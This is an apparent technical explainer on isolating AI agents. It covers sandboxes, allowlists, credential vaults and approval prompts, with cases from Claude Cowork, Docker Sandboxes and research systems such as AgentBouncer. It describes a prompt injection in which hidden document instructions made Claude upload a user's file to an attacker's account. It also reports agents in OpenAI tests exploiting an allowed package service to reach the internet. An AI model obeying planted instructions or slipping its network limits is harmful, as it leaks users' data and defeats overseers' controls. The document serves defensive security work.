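Making the copy can be quick, because a copy-on-write system shares unchanged data with the original and stores only the differences. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) reports creating such a workspace in less than 350 microseconds and merging small changes in under 1 millisecond. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a similar system for coding agents that took 0.71 to 6.28 milliseconds for 100 to 1,000 files on Apple's file system. The developers made these measurements themselves, but even much slower copying would take little time compared with the model's replies.

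Conflicts are a bigger drawback, because someone has to reconcile the two versions when the developer and the agent edit the same file. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) keeps accepted files apart from proposed changes, identifies conflicts and can undo a merge. It also shows changes in a form that suits each file, such as individual cells in a spreadsheet. That makes them easier to inspect, but the preview code has to parse documents the agent wrote, so it should run in a sandbox too.

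A separate copy protects the host only if someone or something inspects the changes before the merge. In *Fork, Explore, Commit*, several attempts can run in parallel, and the first to commit invalidates the others. This helps with exploring solutions but doesn't make the committed changes safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system in which the user, but not the agent, can accept or discard the agent's changes. The user can also leave the decision for later.

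The comparison also has to include every file. The VS Code guide warns that the editor's list of changes can miss those made by commands and scripts, and advises users to inspect untracked files too. It adds that a Git worktree, a second working folder for the same repository, separates files but doesn't restrict access to the machine. In a worktree, Claude Code's sandbox allows writes to the main repository's shared Git directory so that commits work, but protects the hooks and configuration there.

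Claude Code's cloud sessions separate the copy more completely. Each session runs in its own virtual machine, and a proxy lets it push branches to GitHub but not delete them. A developer can then inspect a branch before merging it. According to Anthropic, the repository's rules determine which branches a session can update, so without branch protection a session may be able to push directly to the main branch.

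For a connector, the separate copy is clearly better and adds almost no work, since each run already has its own output directory. The host application only has to check the files there before importing them. A live folder is easier to defend for a developer working closely with an agent, provided that configuration files stay read-only. A copy is also the better default for unattended work, because nobody benefits from seeing each change immediately.

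## Claude Cowork: data sent out through an approved host

Anthropic launched Claude Cowork in January 2026 as an agent for office work. The user picks a folder, and Claude works on the files in it, often by writing a script and running it immediately. Unlike Claude Code's users, who are mostly developers, most Cowork users couldn't read such a script, so Anthropic ran the code in a virtual machine and limited which hosts it could contact. Two days after the launch, researchers showed that files could be sent out through one of the permitted hosts.

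### A fixed boundary instead of prompts

In the original design, the agent and the code it wrote ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine had its own Linux kernel, file system and process table. Anthropic used Apple's and Microsoft's virtualisation software to separate it from the host. Cowork mounted the chosen folder and Claude's configuration folder inside the virtual machine, and Anthropic intended the rest of the computer to stay out of view.

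Cowork offers three mount modes. In read-only mode, Claude can summarise a folder of contracts but can't change them. Read-write mode also lets it edit and delete files. The third mode allows reading and writing but not deletion, though Claude could presumably still overwrite a file's contents. Companies can restrict which folders their employees may mount.

The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, the operating system's store for passwords and keys. The virtual machine gets only a token for the current session. The token has fewer permissions than the user's login, and Anthropic can revoke it separately.

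Anthropic chose a fixed boundary because approval prompts rely on the user understanding the request. It gives the example of `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, a command that deletes every file ending in `.tmp` in a folder and its subfolders. A developer can work out what the command does, but an accountant can only guess, and an approval based on a guess provides no protection. Felix, an Anthropic engineer who works on Cowork, gave another reason on the forum Hacker News. A separate machine lets Claude install and configure whatever a task needs without changing the user's own computer.

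The original design also had no equivalent of Claude Code's retry outside the sandbox, because the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine and no program outside it was authorized to let a command out.

Cowork still uses approval prompts for some other actions. Anthropic says that, by default, members of an organisation must give approval once per task for connector tools that can change data. An office worker can judge a request to change a calendar entry much more easily than a request to run a shell command.

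### What moved out of the virtual machine

The agent loop is the program that sends the conversation to the model, receives the next action and carries it out. When the loop ran inside the virtual machine, any failure during the machine's start-up made Cowork unusable, and Claude couldn't help the user find the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the loop to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine.

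Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, including those in plugins, from the virtual machine to the host. Inside the virtual machine, the servers were hard to audit and could break when Anthropic updated the machine. Some also needed programs on the host, such as a local database. They now run like any other software the user installs.

Anthropic says that moving the loop had minimal impact on security, because the virtual machine still limits which files and hosts code can reach. That is fair for the scripts Claude writes. But Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* shows that in local sessions the built-in file tools, web fetches and plugin servers now run on the device, where Cowork's own permission system controls access. A bug in that system could expose files that the virtual machine would have hidden. Cowork therefore separates commands from built-in tools in the same way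 as Claude Code.

Cowork handles a failed sandbox better than Claude Code does by default. If the virtual machine can't start, the file and web tools keep working, but shell commands fail with the message "workspace unavailable" instead of running on the host.

Researchers dispute how strong the local boundary is. In July 2026, The Hacker News reported Accomplish AI's claim that code with root access inside the virtual machine could reach the whole Mac, not just the mounted folder. Anthropic closed the firm's report as "informative" without issuing a fix. Anthropic had also rejected an earlier report about the Windows version because an attacker would already need to be able to run code on the host, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026). That reason is partly persuasive for the Windows report, but it doesn't apply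 to the Mac claim, because that code started inside the virtual machine.

The question doesn't apply to most new sessions because they no longer run on the user's computer. Anthropic made cloud execution the default in July, and since October individual subscribers have been able to run only older tasks locally. Each cloud session gets a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, and a proxy outside the sandbox checks its outgoing traffic. Any local file that Claude opens in a cloud session is sent to those servers, so the proxy can't keep it off Anthropic's own systems.

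Isolation also makes it harder for companies to monitor their computers, because security software on the host detects the virtual machine as a single process and can't inspect the programs inside it. Anthropic first offered event logs that administrators could collect afterwards. By November it was testing a way for companies to run their own monitoring software inside the local virtual machine, but not in cloud sessions.

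Anthropic states that the network settings also don't apply to web search, web fetch or MCP servers, and that administrators have to control web search and the Chrome extension separately. But the architecture overview describes the settings as applying to web fetches in local sessions. Administrators who rely on the settings to limit web fetches should test them with a host that the company has not allowed.

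### Files uploaded to a stranger's account

The virtual machine's proxy blocked almost all hosts but allowed `api.anthropic.com`, because Cowork needs it to call Anthropic's model. The same host also provides other functions, including one that stores files in the caller's account.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated an attack in which a document the user had given to Claude contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded a confidential file from the user's folder to that account, and Cowork never asked the user for approval.

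The proxy checked only the request's destination, which was on its approved list. It didn't check whose key the request carried, so it could not distinguish an upload to the user's account from one to a stranger's.

PromptArmor, a security firm, credits the researcher Johann Rehberger with finding the same flaw in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and says that Anthropic acknowledged his report without fixing the problem. When Cowork launched, Anthropic advised users to watch for suspicious actions and keep sensitive files away from the agent. PromptArmor objected that people who aren't programmers can't reasonably be expected to recognise such actions. The objection seems right, and Anthropic makes the same argument for choosing a virtual machine over prompts.

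A better model would have reduced the risk without removing it. PromptArmor's main demonstration used Haiku, Anthropic's smaller model, but the larger Opus 4.5 also uploaded customer records in a second test. Anthropic reports that on one prompt injection benchmark, attacks on the later Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5 or 6% of the time when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts.

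### A repair that checks the session's token

Anthropic added a second proxy, this time inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to its API. The proxy decrypts each request and forwards it only if it contains the token that Cowork gave to the session. A request with an attacker's key now fails, even though its destination is still on the allowlist.

The proxy also blocks web request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address. Otherwise, a program in the sandbox could use those servers to contact a host that isn't on the sandbox's allowlist.

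Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't perform it. On the servers, a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer's program, and the attacker's key is valid. Only the machine that started the session can match the session to its correct token.

A program that gained root access inside the virtual machine might disable or bypass the proxy, which runs there too. A proxy on the host could make the same comparison if Cowork gave it the token, and sandboxed code would have more difficulty tampering with it. Moving the agent loop may also have made a simpler fix possible, because code in the virtual machine may not need Anthropic's API at all if only the host application contacts the model.

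The repair covers one host. If a company also allows a file-sharing service, the same kind of upload can succeed there until someone adds a similar check.

### An allowed host is a grant of capability

Before the disclosure, Anthropic treated its allowlist as a list of safe destinations. It now describes each entry as a "capability grant", because allowing a host lets the sandboxed code use every function the host offers. The entry for `api.anthropic.com` permitted calls to the model, but also file uploads to any Anthropic account.

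Anthropic also counts the case as evidence that custom components are weaker than established ones, since the virtual machine held and Anthropic's own proxy failed. The empty-list flaw in sandbox-runtime fits that lesson better, because the proxy in this case enforced its rule correctly. The mistake was in deciding that a host name was enough to make a request safe, so a reviewer could have read all the proxy's code without finding a bug.

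If an entry grants capabilities, a person who approves a declared host needs to know what the host lets people do, as well as who owns it. Services where anyone can open an account are the hardest to allow safely, because an attacker can receive data there without controlling any of the service's computers. These include code-hosting sites, cloud storage and most AI providers. A supplier's server that accepts no uploads is much safer, although it can still log whatever a request contains.

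Some hosts can also contact other hosts for the caller. A package mirror downloads from public registries, and a translation service may fetch any web page whose address it is given. Allowing such a host can give sandboxed code indirect access to everything the host can reach. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal tests exploited flaws in a package service they were allowed to use and made it their main route to the public internet, OpenAI reported in August.

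The harm a connector can do at an approved host also depends on what its key permits. The electricity connector's key might allow it to change the company's contract as well as read meter data. If the key could only read meter data, even a malicious connector could do little at `readings.example`.

### Four levels of control

Network controls differ in how much of a request they can see. Each level below adds information to the one before it.

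| Level | What it can check | What it cannot see | Effect on the Cowork upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Numeric internet address and port | Which site at that address the program wants, and the contents of the request | Allows it |
| Domain | The host name the program supplies | Which function the request uses, and for whose account | Allows it |
| Method and path | Whether the request is meant to read or send data, and which function it calls | Whose account receives the data | Blocks it only if the rules forbid all uploads |
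| Account or content | The key or token, and the data in the request | The purpose of a permitted request, and data that the code has disguised | Blocks it by rejecting the wrong key |

A firewall that filters by IP address has very little information for judging a connection. Joos and Pradel (2026) point out in *AgentBouncer* that installing a package and sending data to an attacker can both appear as a connection to an IP address on port 443. Many unrelated websites also share addresses, and a website's address can change often.

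A domain rule is easier to understand and maintain, which is probably why so many sandboxes use nothing stricter. It keeps code away from servers unrelated to its task, but it fails when the attacker can use the same service as the victim.

A web request has a method, such as `GET`, which normally asks for data, or `POST`, which normally sends it. Its path, the part of the address after the host name, usually identifies a function. A proxy could limit the electricity connector to `GET` requests to `/v1/readings` with one date in a fixed format. The connector could then download readings but not change the contract, even if its key permitted changes. The fixed format matters because a `GET` request can also carry data out, for example as extra text in the address.

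Suppose the supplier also asks customers to upload photos of their meters. The path rule then has to allow uploads, whether they use the company's account or a stranger's. Checking the key would block uploads that use a stranger's account, but it would not stop the connector from changing the contract, since that request carries the company's own key. The electricity company therefore needs both rules.

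Checking content requires judgement, unlike checking an account, where the token either matches or doesn't. A filter can search for text that looks like a password, but malicious code can encode the text first. A customer list may also be appropriate in one upload and a leak in another.

The two more detailed levels require a decrypting proxy, which can read every key that passes through it. Programs in the sandbox must also accept the proxy's certificate in place of the real server's, and some don't. Anthropic's fix limits these problems by decrypting traffic to only one host.

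### AgentBouncer: a model decides on each request

Fixed rules work for a connector because someone can describe its requests in advance. A coding agent may need a different set of hosts and functions for each task. Joos and Pradel built AgentBouncer, a system in which a language model decides which of these to allow as the agent works.

When the agent runs a command, the kernel pauses the relevant system calls and passes them to AgentBouncer. Programs can connect only to their own machine or to AgentBouncer's proxy, which decrypts each web request and extracts its method, full address and body. AgentBouncer first looks for an earlier decision in the same run or a match in a fixed list of 60 permissions. If it finds neither, it checks whether the model has already approved a wider group of files or addresses.

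It calls the model only after this, passing it the user's task, the current command, the agent's stated reason for the command, and the request. The model assesses whether the request is necessary and safe. It should refuse anything unsafe and apply a stricter safety standard to requests that seem less necessary. A refused request fails with a permission error, but the rest of the command can continue.

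Joos and Pradel tested the system with 340 attacks. They combined 85 harmful goals with ordinary programming tasks and delivered each goal in four ways: through instructions in the task, a malicious tool, a script already on the machine, and code in the project. GPT-5.6 Luna was both the agent's model and the deciding model.

| Measure | No defence | AgentBouncer |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 99.41% | 10.59% |
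| Programming tasks solved, without attacks | 71.47% | 72.94% |
| Harmless commands with at least one wrong refusal | None | 3.42% |
| Harmless commands that failed because of the defence | None | 0.25% |
| Average time per task, without attacks | 60 seconds | 108 seconds |

The defence cost an extra 0.36 US cents per task, or 38% more than running the agent alone. The extra cost was low because the model made only about 8 of roughly 28,000 decisions per task. The delay of about 47 seconds would annoy a developer waiting for a small change but hardly matter in an overnight job.

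Most wrong refusals did little harm because programs could continue without the refused file. Most successful attacks used requests that weren't clearly dangerous, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. Others succeeded because the model was given the body of a web request but not the text that a program wrote to a file. Five of 20 attempts to put malicious code in the shell's start-up file succeeded.

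The results for network attacks give some support for inspecting whole requests. AgentBouncer's model classified the connection to the attacker as safe in 2 of 100 such attacks, compared with 32 for AgentSentinel, an earlier system that also uses a language model but has no access to the full address or body of a request. The two systems differ in other ways too, so the extra information may explain only part of the gap.

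The tests don't show that AgentBouncer would have stopped the Cowork upload. The data-theft attacks in those tests sent files to servers that the researchers ran as the attacker, and a model can recognise such servers as unrelated to the task. In the Cowork case, the destination was a service the agent had good reason to use. API keys usually travel in a header, and Joos and Pradel don't list headers among the information their model receives. AgentBouncer might have refused the upload as unnecessary, but it probably couldn't have detected that the account was wrong. Anthropic's simple comparison of tokens is a more reliable way to detect that.

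A model that makes security decisions can also be misled. AgentBouncer doesn't show its model the output of tools, but planted text can still influence the task description and the agent's stated reasons. Attacks that included instructions in the task succeeded 14.12% of the time, compared with 7.06% for other attacks. The researchers adapted their attacks from an existing benchmark, and attacks designed specifically against AgentBouncer might succeed more often.

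When Joos and Pradel removed the model and refused everything outside the fixed list, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its tasks. The list was general and didn't even let the agent write to the project, so the result is weak evidence about rules written for a particular job. Joos and Pradel accept that fixed rules may be enough for tasks with a known pattern. The electricity connector makes the same request every night, so a rule that fixes its host, method, path and key would use fewer resources than a model and be easier to check.

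## Credentials and changing host lists: connector vaults, OpenShell and Docker Sandboxes

A fixed rule can limit the electricity connector to one host, method and path, but the connector must also prove to the supplier that it acts for the company. It does this with an API key. In the first design, the host application put this key in a file inside the sandbox. The supplier needs the key with every request, but the connector doesn't need to read it. Several sandbox products now add the key only after the request has left the sandbox.

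### Why the connector should not hold its key

A copied key usually works from any computer, long after the sandbox has closed. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment in which two Stony Brook University researchers hid decoy keys in 300 public software images. In the first round of 100 images, strangers first used the keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, after a median of 51 seconds, and had used all of them within 15 minutes. A public registry is about the worst place to leak a key, so a thief who takes one from a sandbox may be slower, but the owner still can't count on noticing the leak and cancelling the key in time.

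Keys also spread without any attack. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces how a key that a user pastes into a chat with an agent can be copied into the conversation history, logs, stored memories, generated code and error messages. The user can't easily find all the copies afterwards.

A key hidden inside the sandbox can still be stolen. Daytona, a company that hosts sandboxes, kept a customer's API credential in the memory of a process inside each sandbox. Daytona's default image let any user become root without a password, so anyone with a shell there could read the credential and impersonate the customer, according to the company's *Security Advisory* (2026). Daytona patched the flaw the day a researcher reported it. Keys can also enter a sandbox by accident. Until late July 2026, SSH sessions into Docker's sandboxes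 copied environment variables such as `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` from the developer's computer by default, according to Docker's release notes (2026).

### A request through a vault

A vault is a service outside the sandbox that stores keys and adds them to requests. With a vault, the electricity connector would download its readings like this:

1. An administrator stores the supplier's key in the vault, together with the declared host and the part of the request where the supplier expects the key.
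2. The connector prepares a request for yesterday's readings. It names the vault's record, `meter`, and includes no key.
3. The service compares the request's destination with the host in that record.
4. If they match, the service adds the key and sends the request to `readings.example`.
5. The supplier's reply goes back to the connector.

This falls between the two designs for the electricity connector. The connector still composes its own requests, so it can follow page tokens and handle complicated logins, but it never holds the key. The service has to see each request unencrypted to add the key, so it is part of the trusted computing base.

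A vault protects keys from the code in the sandbox, but it also holds every customer's keys in one place, so a break-in can expose all of them together. Kenney and colleagues mention that Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models and applications, detected unauthorised access to its store of application secrets in 2024 and advised affected users to replace their keys.

### Corvic's test of its own vault

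Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault they tested, Corvic Security Vault. On 27 September 2026, they ran two experiments in the company's own account on the production system. Each gave sandboxed Python code access to one connector. The first used FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the second used GitHub.

The researchers wrote down the expected result of each probe before running it. They needed at least one authenticated request to succeed, because a sandbox with no network would also have leaked nothing. They also called echo services, which are public websites that return a copy of any request they receive. If the vault had added the key to every outgoing request, the copy would have shown it.

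| What the test code tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Call GitHub's user endpoint without supplying a key | Succeeded as the authenticated user |
| Search 20 environment variables and the process's environment file | No key |
| Look in 12 common locations for credential files | None of the files existed |
| Inspect its own GitHub request before sending it | No authorisation header |
| Call three echo services | Replies arrived without a key |
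| Call OpenAI's API, including while the GitHub connector was attached | Refused for missing authentication |
| Ask the cloud metadata services of Amazon and Google for the machine's own credentials | No answer within 6 seconds |
| Call FRED through its connector | Failed because the key was in the wrong part of the request |

All 16 probes that the researchers scored for security gave the expected result, but one of the two connectors tested, FRED, didn't work. FRED expects its key as a URL parameter, but the vault's record put it in a header, so FRED refused the request. The researchers scored whether connectors worked separately from security, which is reasonable because no key leaked.

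The test is useful evidence that the vault does its basic job, but weak evidence that it would stop a determined attacker, because the probes mostly looked for keys in the usual places and recognised them by common formats. The researchers didn't test redirects, changes to a host's address record during a session, or a declared host under an attacker's control. They also didn't verify how the vault encrypts keys or separates customers, and they call for independent penetration testing.

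The echo services' replies also show that test code with only a GitHub or FRED connector could still contact unrelated websites. The vault kept the key from those sites, but nothing in the experiment would have stopped the code from sending them the data it had downloaded. Kenney and colleagues list an allowlist for outgoing traffic as a separate measure, and a connector that handles private data needs one.

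### What the vault protects and what it leaves open

Vendors often say that the key never enters the sandbox in this arrangement. That doesn't mean the key is safe from misuse, though a buyer could easily read it that way. There are three different claims here, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the code can't read the key. Corvic's results support this under ordinary conditions. It also depends on the declared host, because if the host's error messages repeat the request's headers, they would send the key back into the sandbox. A vault could remove the key from replies before passing them on.

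The next claim is that the key goes only to the declared host. This doesn't follow from the first, because a service could hide the key from the code and still attach it to a request to the wrong server. The service has to check every destination, including those it reaches through redirects, against a host list that the untrusted code can't change.

The strongest claim is that the code can't misuse what the key permits. If the electricity connector's key also covers contract changes, the connector can send a contract change to `readings.example`. The vault will confirm that the host is correct, add the right key and forward the request, so the company gets a new contract even though both weaker claims hold.

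Kenney and colleagues connect this to the "confused deputy" problem that Hardy described in 1988, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of another program that shouldn't have that authority. They score eight threats before and after adding the vault, on a scale up to 25. The score for a key pasted into a prompt falls from 25 to 4, while the score for a connector with excessive permissions falls only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgements, but the difference makes sense because a vault changes who holds a key without changing the key's permissions.

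Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in small virtual machines. According to Docker, a developer's SSH keys stay on the host, but by default a sandbox can ask a program there to sign login requests with them. Code in the sandbox can therefore try to log in to any permitted server that accepts one of those keys. Keeping the keys on the host still helps, because the code loses this ability when the sandbox stops, whereas a thief could keep using a copied key.

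Supporting the third claim requires limiting the key or the requests. A key that can only read meter data is the better choice where the supplier offers one, because the supplier enforces the limit whatever the vault does. In the decoy experiment, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody managed to spend the owners' money with those. Where no such key exists, the proxy can restrict the requests. A Cloudflare example does this with a rule that refuses every method except `GET`. The rule is separate from the code that handles keys for particular hosts.

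### OpenShell: a person approves each new host

Even the second claim is only as reliable as the host list, which may need to change. A supplier may move its service to a new address, or an agent may need a library from an unexpected registry. NVIDIA OpenShell, a sandbox runtime for AI agents, lets an operator add hosts while the agent works.

OpenShell blocks every outgoing connection that its policy doesn't list, from the first attempt. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime blocks unauthorized agent network connections during development by default?* (2026) explains that the policy supplied with the standard image already covers Claude Code, package installation and Git. Anyone using OpenShell for a connector should remove the entries the connector doesn't need.

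When a program tries to contact an unlisted host, OpenShell blocks the connection and shows the request in a terminal window on the host machine. According to NVIDIA's *What's the best way to require human approval before an AI agent* (2026), the operator sees the host, the port and the program file that made the request, and can approve or refuse it. OpenShell adds an approved host to the running policy without restarting the sandbox.

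The name of the program file helps in some cases, because a request to a code-hosting site looks normal from Git but not from an image converter. For a Python connector, though, the file is probably the Python interpreter, which doesn't identify the script or its version. NVIDIA's description of the prompt also doesn't mention the function that the program would use. As the Cowork upload showed, approving a host grants access to everything it offers.

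An approval survives restarts of the sandbox but ends when someone destroys the sandbox and creates a new one, which starts with the original policy. How long an approval lasts therefore depends on the life of the sandbox, not on the code inside. If an operator approves a host for one version of a connector and an agent later rewrites the connector, the new version can use the same host. The operator has to approve the host again after someone rebuilds the sandbox, even if the code is identical.

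An operator can avoid the repeated question by putting the host in the original policy. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* similarly recommends starting each project with a restrictive network profile and listing its extra domains in a file stored beside the code. A reviewer can then see changes to the host list in the project's history, which is harder with approvals given in a terminal window. But an agent may be able to edit the file, so a person should check it before the next sandbox uses it.

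### Docker Sandboxes: the approved hosts that nobody checked

Docker Sandboxes uses the same basic arrangement as Corvic's vault. The agent sends requests with a placeholder, and a proxy on the host machine replaces it with the real key. A kit, which is a packaged configuration for an agent, lists the hosts that should receive the key. A kit can come from an outside author, so it has the same role as a connector's manifest.

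Version 0.43.0, released on 15 September 2026, introduced a consent system for these kits. When a developer approved a kit's request for a key, Docker Sandboxes saved the service's name, such as Anthropic, and the domains the developer had agreed to. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) explains that the proxy checked only whether the developer had ever approved the service. It took the destination from the current version of the kit without checking it against the saved domains.

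The publisher of an approved kit could therefore release an update with a different destination, and the proxy would send the developer's real key there without a new prompt. Peyton Kennedy, who found the flaw, describes it in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*. He confirmed it with a dummy key and a test server on his own machine. The virtual machine worked as intended, and the key never entered it.

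Docker agrees, in a description reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), that the product recorded the approved destinations but didn't enforce them. Docker also says an attack required an earlier approval and a developer who then launched the changed kit.

Several other choices made the flaw worse. The Hacker News reports that an approval outlived the sandbox it was given for, unlike in OpenShell. A changed kit could also add its own server to the network allowlist without approval, so the network limit gave no extra protection. Stored keys were available to every sandbox on the machine by default. The log recorded that the connection was allowed, but not that the proxy had added a key to it.

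Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026, about eleven weeks after introducing it. The proxy now enforces the approved destinations, with separate lists for API keys and for OAuth, a login system that issues tokens. The new version also ignores any approval that lists no destination, according to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*. This is the safe way to handle an empty list, which sandbox-runtime had got wrong a year earlier. Docker had made a similar change on 3 November, when it stopped adding custom keys with no destination host to requests, according to its release notes (2026).

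Nobody has reported an attack that used the flaw. Thirteen built-in integrations shared the faulty code, including those for OpenAI, GitHub and Google, but Kennedy tested only the one for Anthropic. He scores the flaw 6.9 on the current version of the standard ten-point severity scale, while Docker scores it 5.6, because only Kennedy counts harm to the account that the stolen key opens. His score seems closer to what a developer would care about, since an attacker could run up charges on the account or change source code.

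Updating fixes the flaw but doesn't secure a key that has already leaked. The log may still show a connection to an unfamiliar host, but not whether a key was sent to it. PCQuest advises developers to replace keys that may be compromised and to check billing records and repository activity. For anyone who ran an updated third-party kit during those eleven weeks, replacing the key is probably easier than confirming that it is safe.

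### Approving one exact version

The developer in this case approved a kit by name, and the kit's contents later changed. This can happen whenever a name refers to its owner's latest release. Docker's built-in agents, for example, now come from kits labeled `latest`. That may be acceptable when the user already trusts the supplier to update the sandbox itself, but it is a poor basis for giving a stranger's code a credential.

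A safer rule is that an approval applies to one exact version of the code, the manifest and the host list, and lapses when any of them changes. The host application can enforce this with digests. A digest is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and with a secure method such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice produce a different file with the same digest. The approval for the electricity connector might look like this, with the digests shortened:

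```json
{
  "connector": "meter",
  "code_sha256": "9f2c...e1",
  "libraries_sha256": "c07d...5a",
  "manifest_sha256": "41ab...38",
  "hosts": ["readings.example"],
  "key": "supplier-read-only"
}
```

Before each run, the host application recalculates the digests and compares them with those in the approval. If any differ, the connector doesn't start and the vault doesn't release the connector's key. If they all match, the application must run the same copy it checked. The approval must be stored where neither the connector nor the agent can edit it.

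The proxy needs a separate check that compares every request with the hosts permitted in the approval, never those in the current manifest. Either check would have stopped the Docker flaw, and with both, one mistake in the host application doesn't expose the key.

The separate host list gives the proxy something simple to enforce, even though the manifest's digest already covers those hosts. It also lets the application show a person what has changed, with a prompt such as "This update adds the host `stats.example`", which is much better than "this connector has changed".

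The library digest matters because a library update can change what the connector does without changing the connector's own code. Digests don't cover code downloaded later, so a connector with network access could still fetch new code from its declared host and run it, unless the reviewer has ruled that out.

Docker has supported signed kits since August 2026, and administrators can require them. A signature shows who published a kit and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't help if the publisher turns malicious or loses control of the signing key, because the harmful update will also have a valid signature.

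Docker's fix only partly follows this rule. As Docker and the news reports describe it, version 0.55.0 ties the key to the approved hosts but not to the rest of the kit. An update that keeps the same hosts could presumably still use the key in new ways without a prompt.

### The cost in prompts

Suppose a company has 20 connectors and each changes twice a month, counting library updates. Under the strict rule, someone has to approve 480 changes a year. If only host list changes needed approval, and each list changed once a year, there would be 20 approvals. Most of the 460 extra approvals would be for harmless updates. If 50 employees each had to approve every update on their own computers, the total would reach 24,000 a year, which would make approval fatigue likely.

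Improvements to the checks can also cause prompts. In November, Docker warned that users might have to reconfirm existing kit permissions after an upgrade, even if the kits hadn't changed, because version 0.54.0 used stronger digests. OpenShell's rule can lead to repeated prompts too. NVIDIA advises rebuilding sandboxes regularly, and an operator who took that to mean every working day and approved the same three extra hosts each time would answer about 60 prompts a month without learning anything new.

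The company can reduce the number of approval requests without weakening the rule. One administrator can approve a version for everyone, and the host application can collect routine updates into a monthly batch. It can also keep running the old version until the new one is approved, so nobody feels pressed to approve it just to get the readings back. Docker avoids some prompts by separating small requests from larger ones. An administrator can let a kit open an automatically assigned port that only the developer's own machine can reach, without asking each time, but a fixed port still needs approval.

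Delaying updates is also risky, because an update may fix a security flaw in the connector or one of its libraries. Reviewing updates in monthly batches could leave the flawed version running for weeks. Urgent fixes therefore need to reach a reviewer sooner. But a malicious author can also label an update as urgent, so the reviewer should still compare the new code and host list with the approved version before the vault releases the key.

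## Human review after automated checks: generated SDKs and data pipelines

Before a reviewer sees a new or updated connector, the host application can run automated validation on it, such as schema checks, tests on sample data, static analysis and a trial run in a sandbox. In 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley proposed that web agents should operate websites through generated code, and they had to decide how far to trust such checks.

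### Why a generated SDK has to be trusted

A web agent carries out tasks on websites, such as finding the best headphones under $200 and adding them to a cart. Most web agents repeatedly look at a page and choose an action. A product page contains reviews and advertisements from strangers, so the model's input includes their text when it chooses what to do next.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the model should write the whole program before it sees any web page. To buy headphones, for example, the program would search the shop, drop everything above $200, sort the rest by rating and add the first result to the cart. A fake review might still change which product comes first, but it can't add a step to a program that is already fixed.

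Planning a web task in advance requires functions that cover everything a user can do on the site. Piet and colleagues examined the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, and judged that a model could plan all of them in advance if such functions existed. Often the functions don't exist. For example, the official programming interface for the benchmark's forum supports only 33% of the forum's 129 tasks.

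A developer can fill the gap by having a language model generate a software development kit (SDK), here a library of functions for one site. Each function sends web requests or operates a browser.

The safety of every later program then depends on the SDK. If `get_reviews` also sends data to an outside server, any program that calls it will leak data on every call, even if the program follows exactly the steps the model planned. The SDK's documentation matters too, because the model chooses functions by their descriptions. Piet and colleagues therefore include both the code and the documentation in the trusted computing base.

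The model that generates the SDK may inspect live pages to learn how the site works, and anyone who can post a review there can plant instructions for the model to read. One successful injection at that stage would affect every later task that uses the generated function.

### Checking the SDK before use

Piet and colleagues want developers to either write the SDK by hand or validate it before any agent relies on it. They suggest several checks that developers can combine.

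**Trusted source material.** The generating model can work from the site's own front-end code, or from network traffic the developer recorded with test accounts. This keeps strangers' posts away from the model, but test accounts contain only the cases someone thought to include.

Static analysis examines code without running it. Each SDK function declares whether it reads or changes data, and the analysis compares that declaration with the requests in the function's code. It would reject a version of `get_reviews` that is declared as only reading data but contains a request to change it. The comparison is easy when the code contains fixed addresses and much harder when it builds them as it runs, so a developer could require fixed addresses.

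A person audits each function before it joins the trusted library. They can notice, for example, that `get_price` returns prices without tax. The effect analysis would miss this because the function reads exactly the data it declares.

Piet and colleagues call doing this for many sites, and repeating it whenever a site changes, an open problem. Their group's next system, Baya, avoids the problem by using a library of site functions that Chow, Zhu and colleagues built by hand (*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, 2026). Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks, compared with 66.7% for a step-by-step agent that could also use site interfaces. In a separate benchmark of prompt injection, no attack succeeded against Baya, while 16.2% succeeded against the other agent. Baya was slower, at about 327 seconds per task compared with 87. The results are good evidence for fixing the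 program in advance, but not for generated SDKs, since people built and checked Baya's library.

The manual work also showed that a site's documentation can be unreliable. The benchmark's shop describes product options as optional, but adding clothing to the cart without a size and colour produces an error. A wrong unit, by contrast, usually produces no error. Piet and colleagues say an SDK should document its units because a declared data type doesn't establish what a value means.

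### The lakehouse: a person approves the merge

Human approval can also come later, after the code has run but before anyone uses its results. Tagliabue and Greco (2025), in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, describe this arrangement for a data lakehouse, a system that stores large collections of files and lets people query them as tables. They work for Bauplan, the company that makes the lakehouse. Its customers run pipelines, which are chains of steps that turn source tables into new ones. When a pipeline breaks, an agent can repair it as follows:

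1. The agent changes the code and starts a run. Each step runs in isolation without internet access, and the platform reads and writes the tables on its behalf.
2. The run reads production data but writes its results to a branch, a separate version of the tables.
3. A verifier, which is a function written by the data's owner, tests the branch and either accepts or rejects it.
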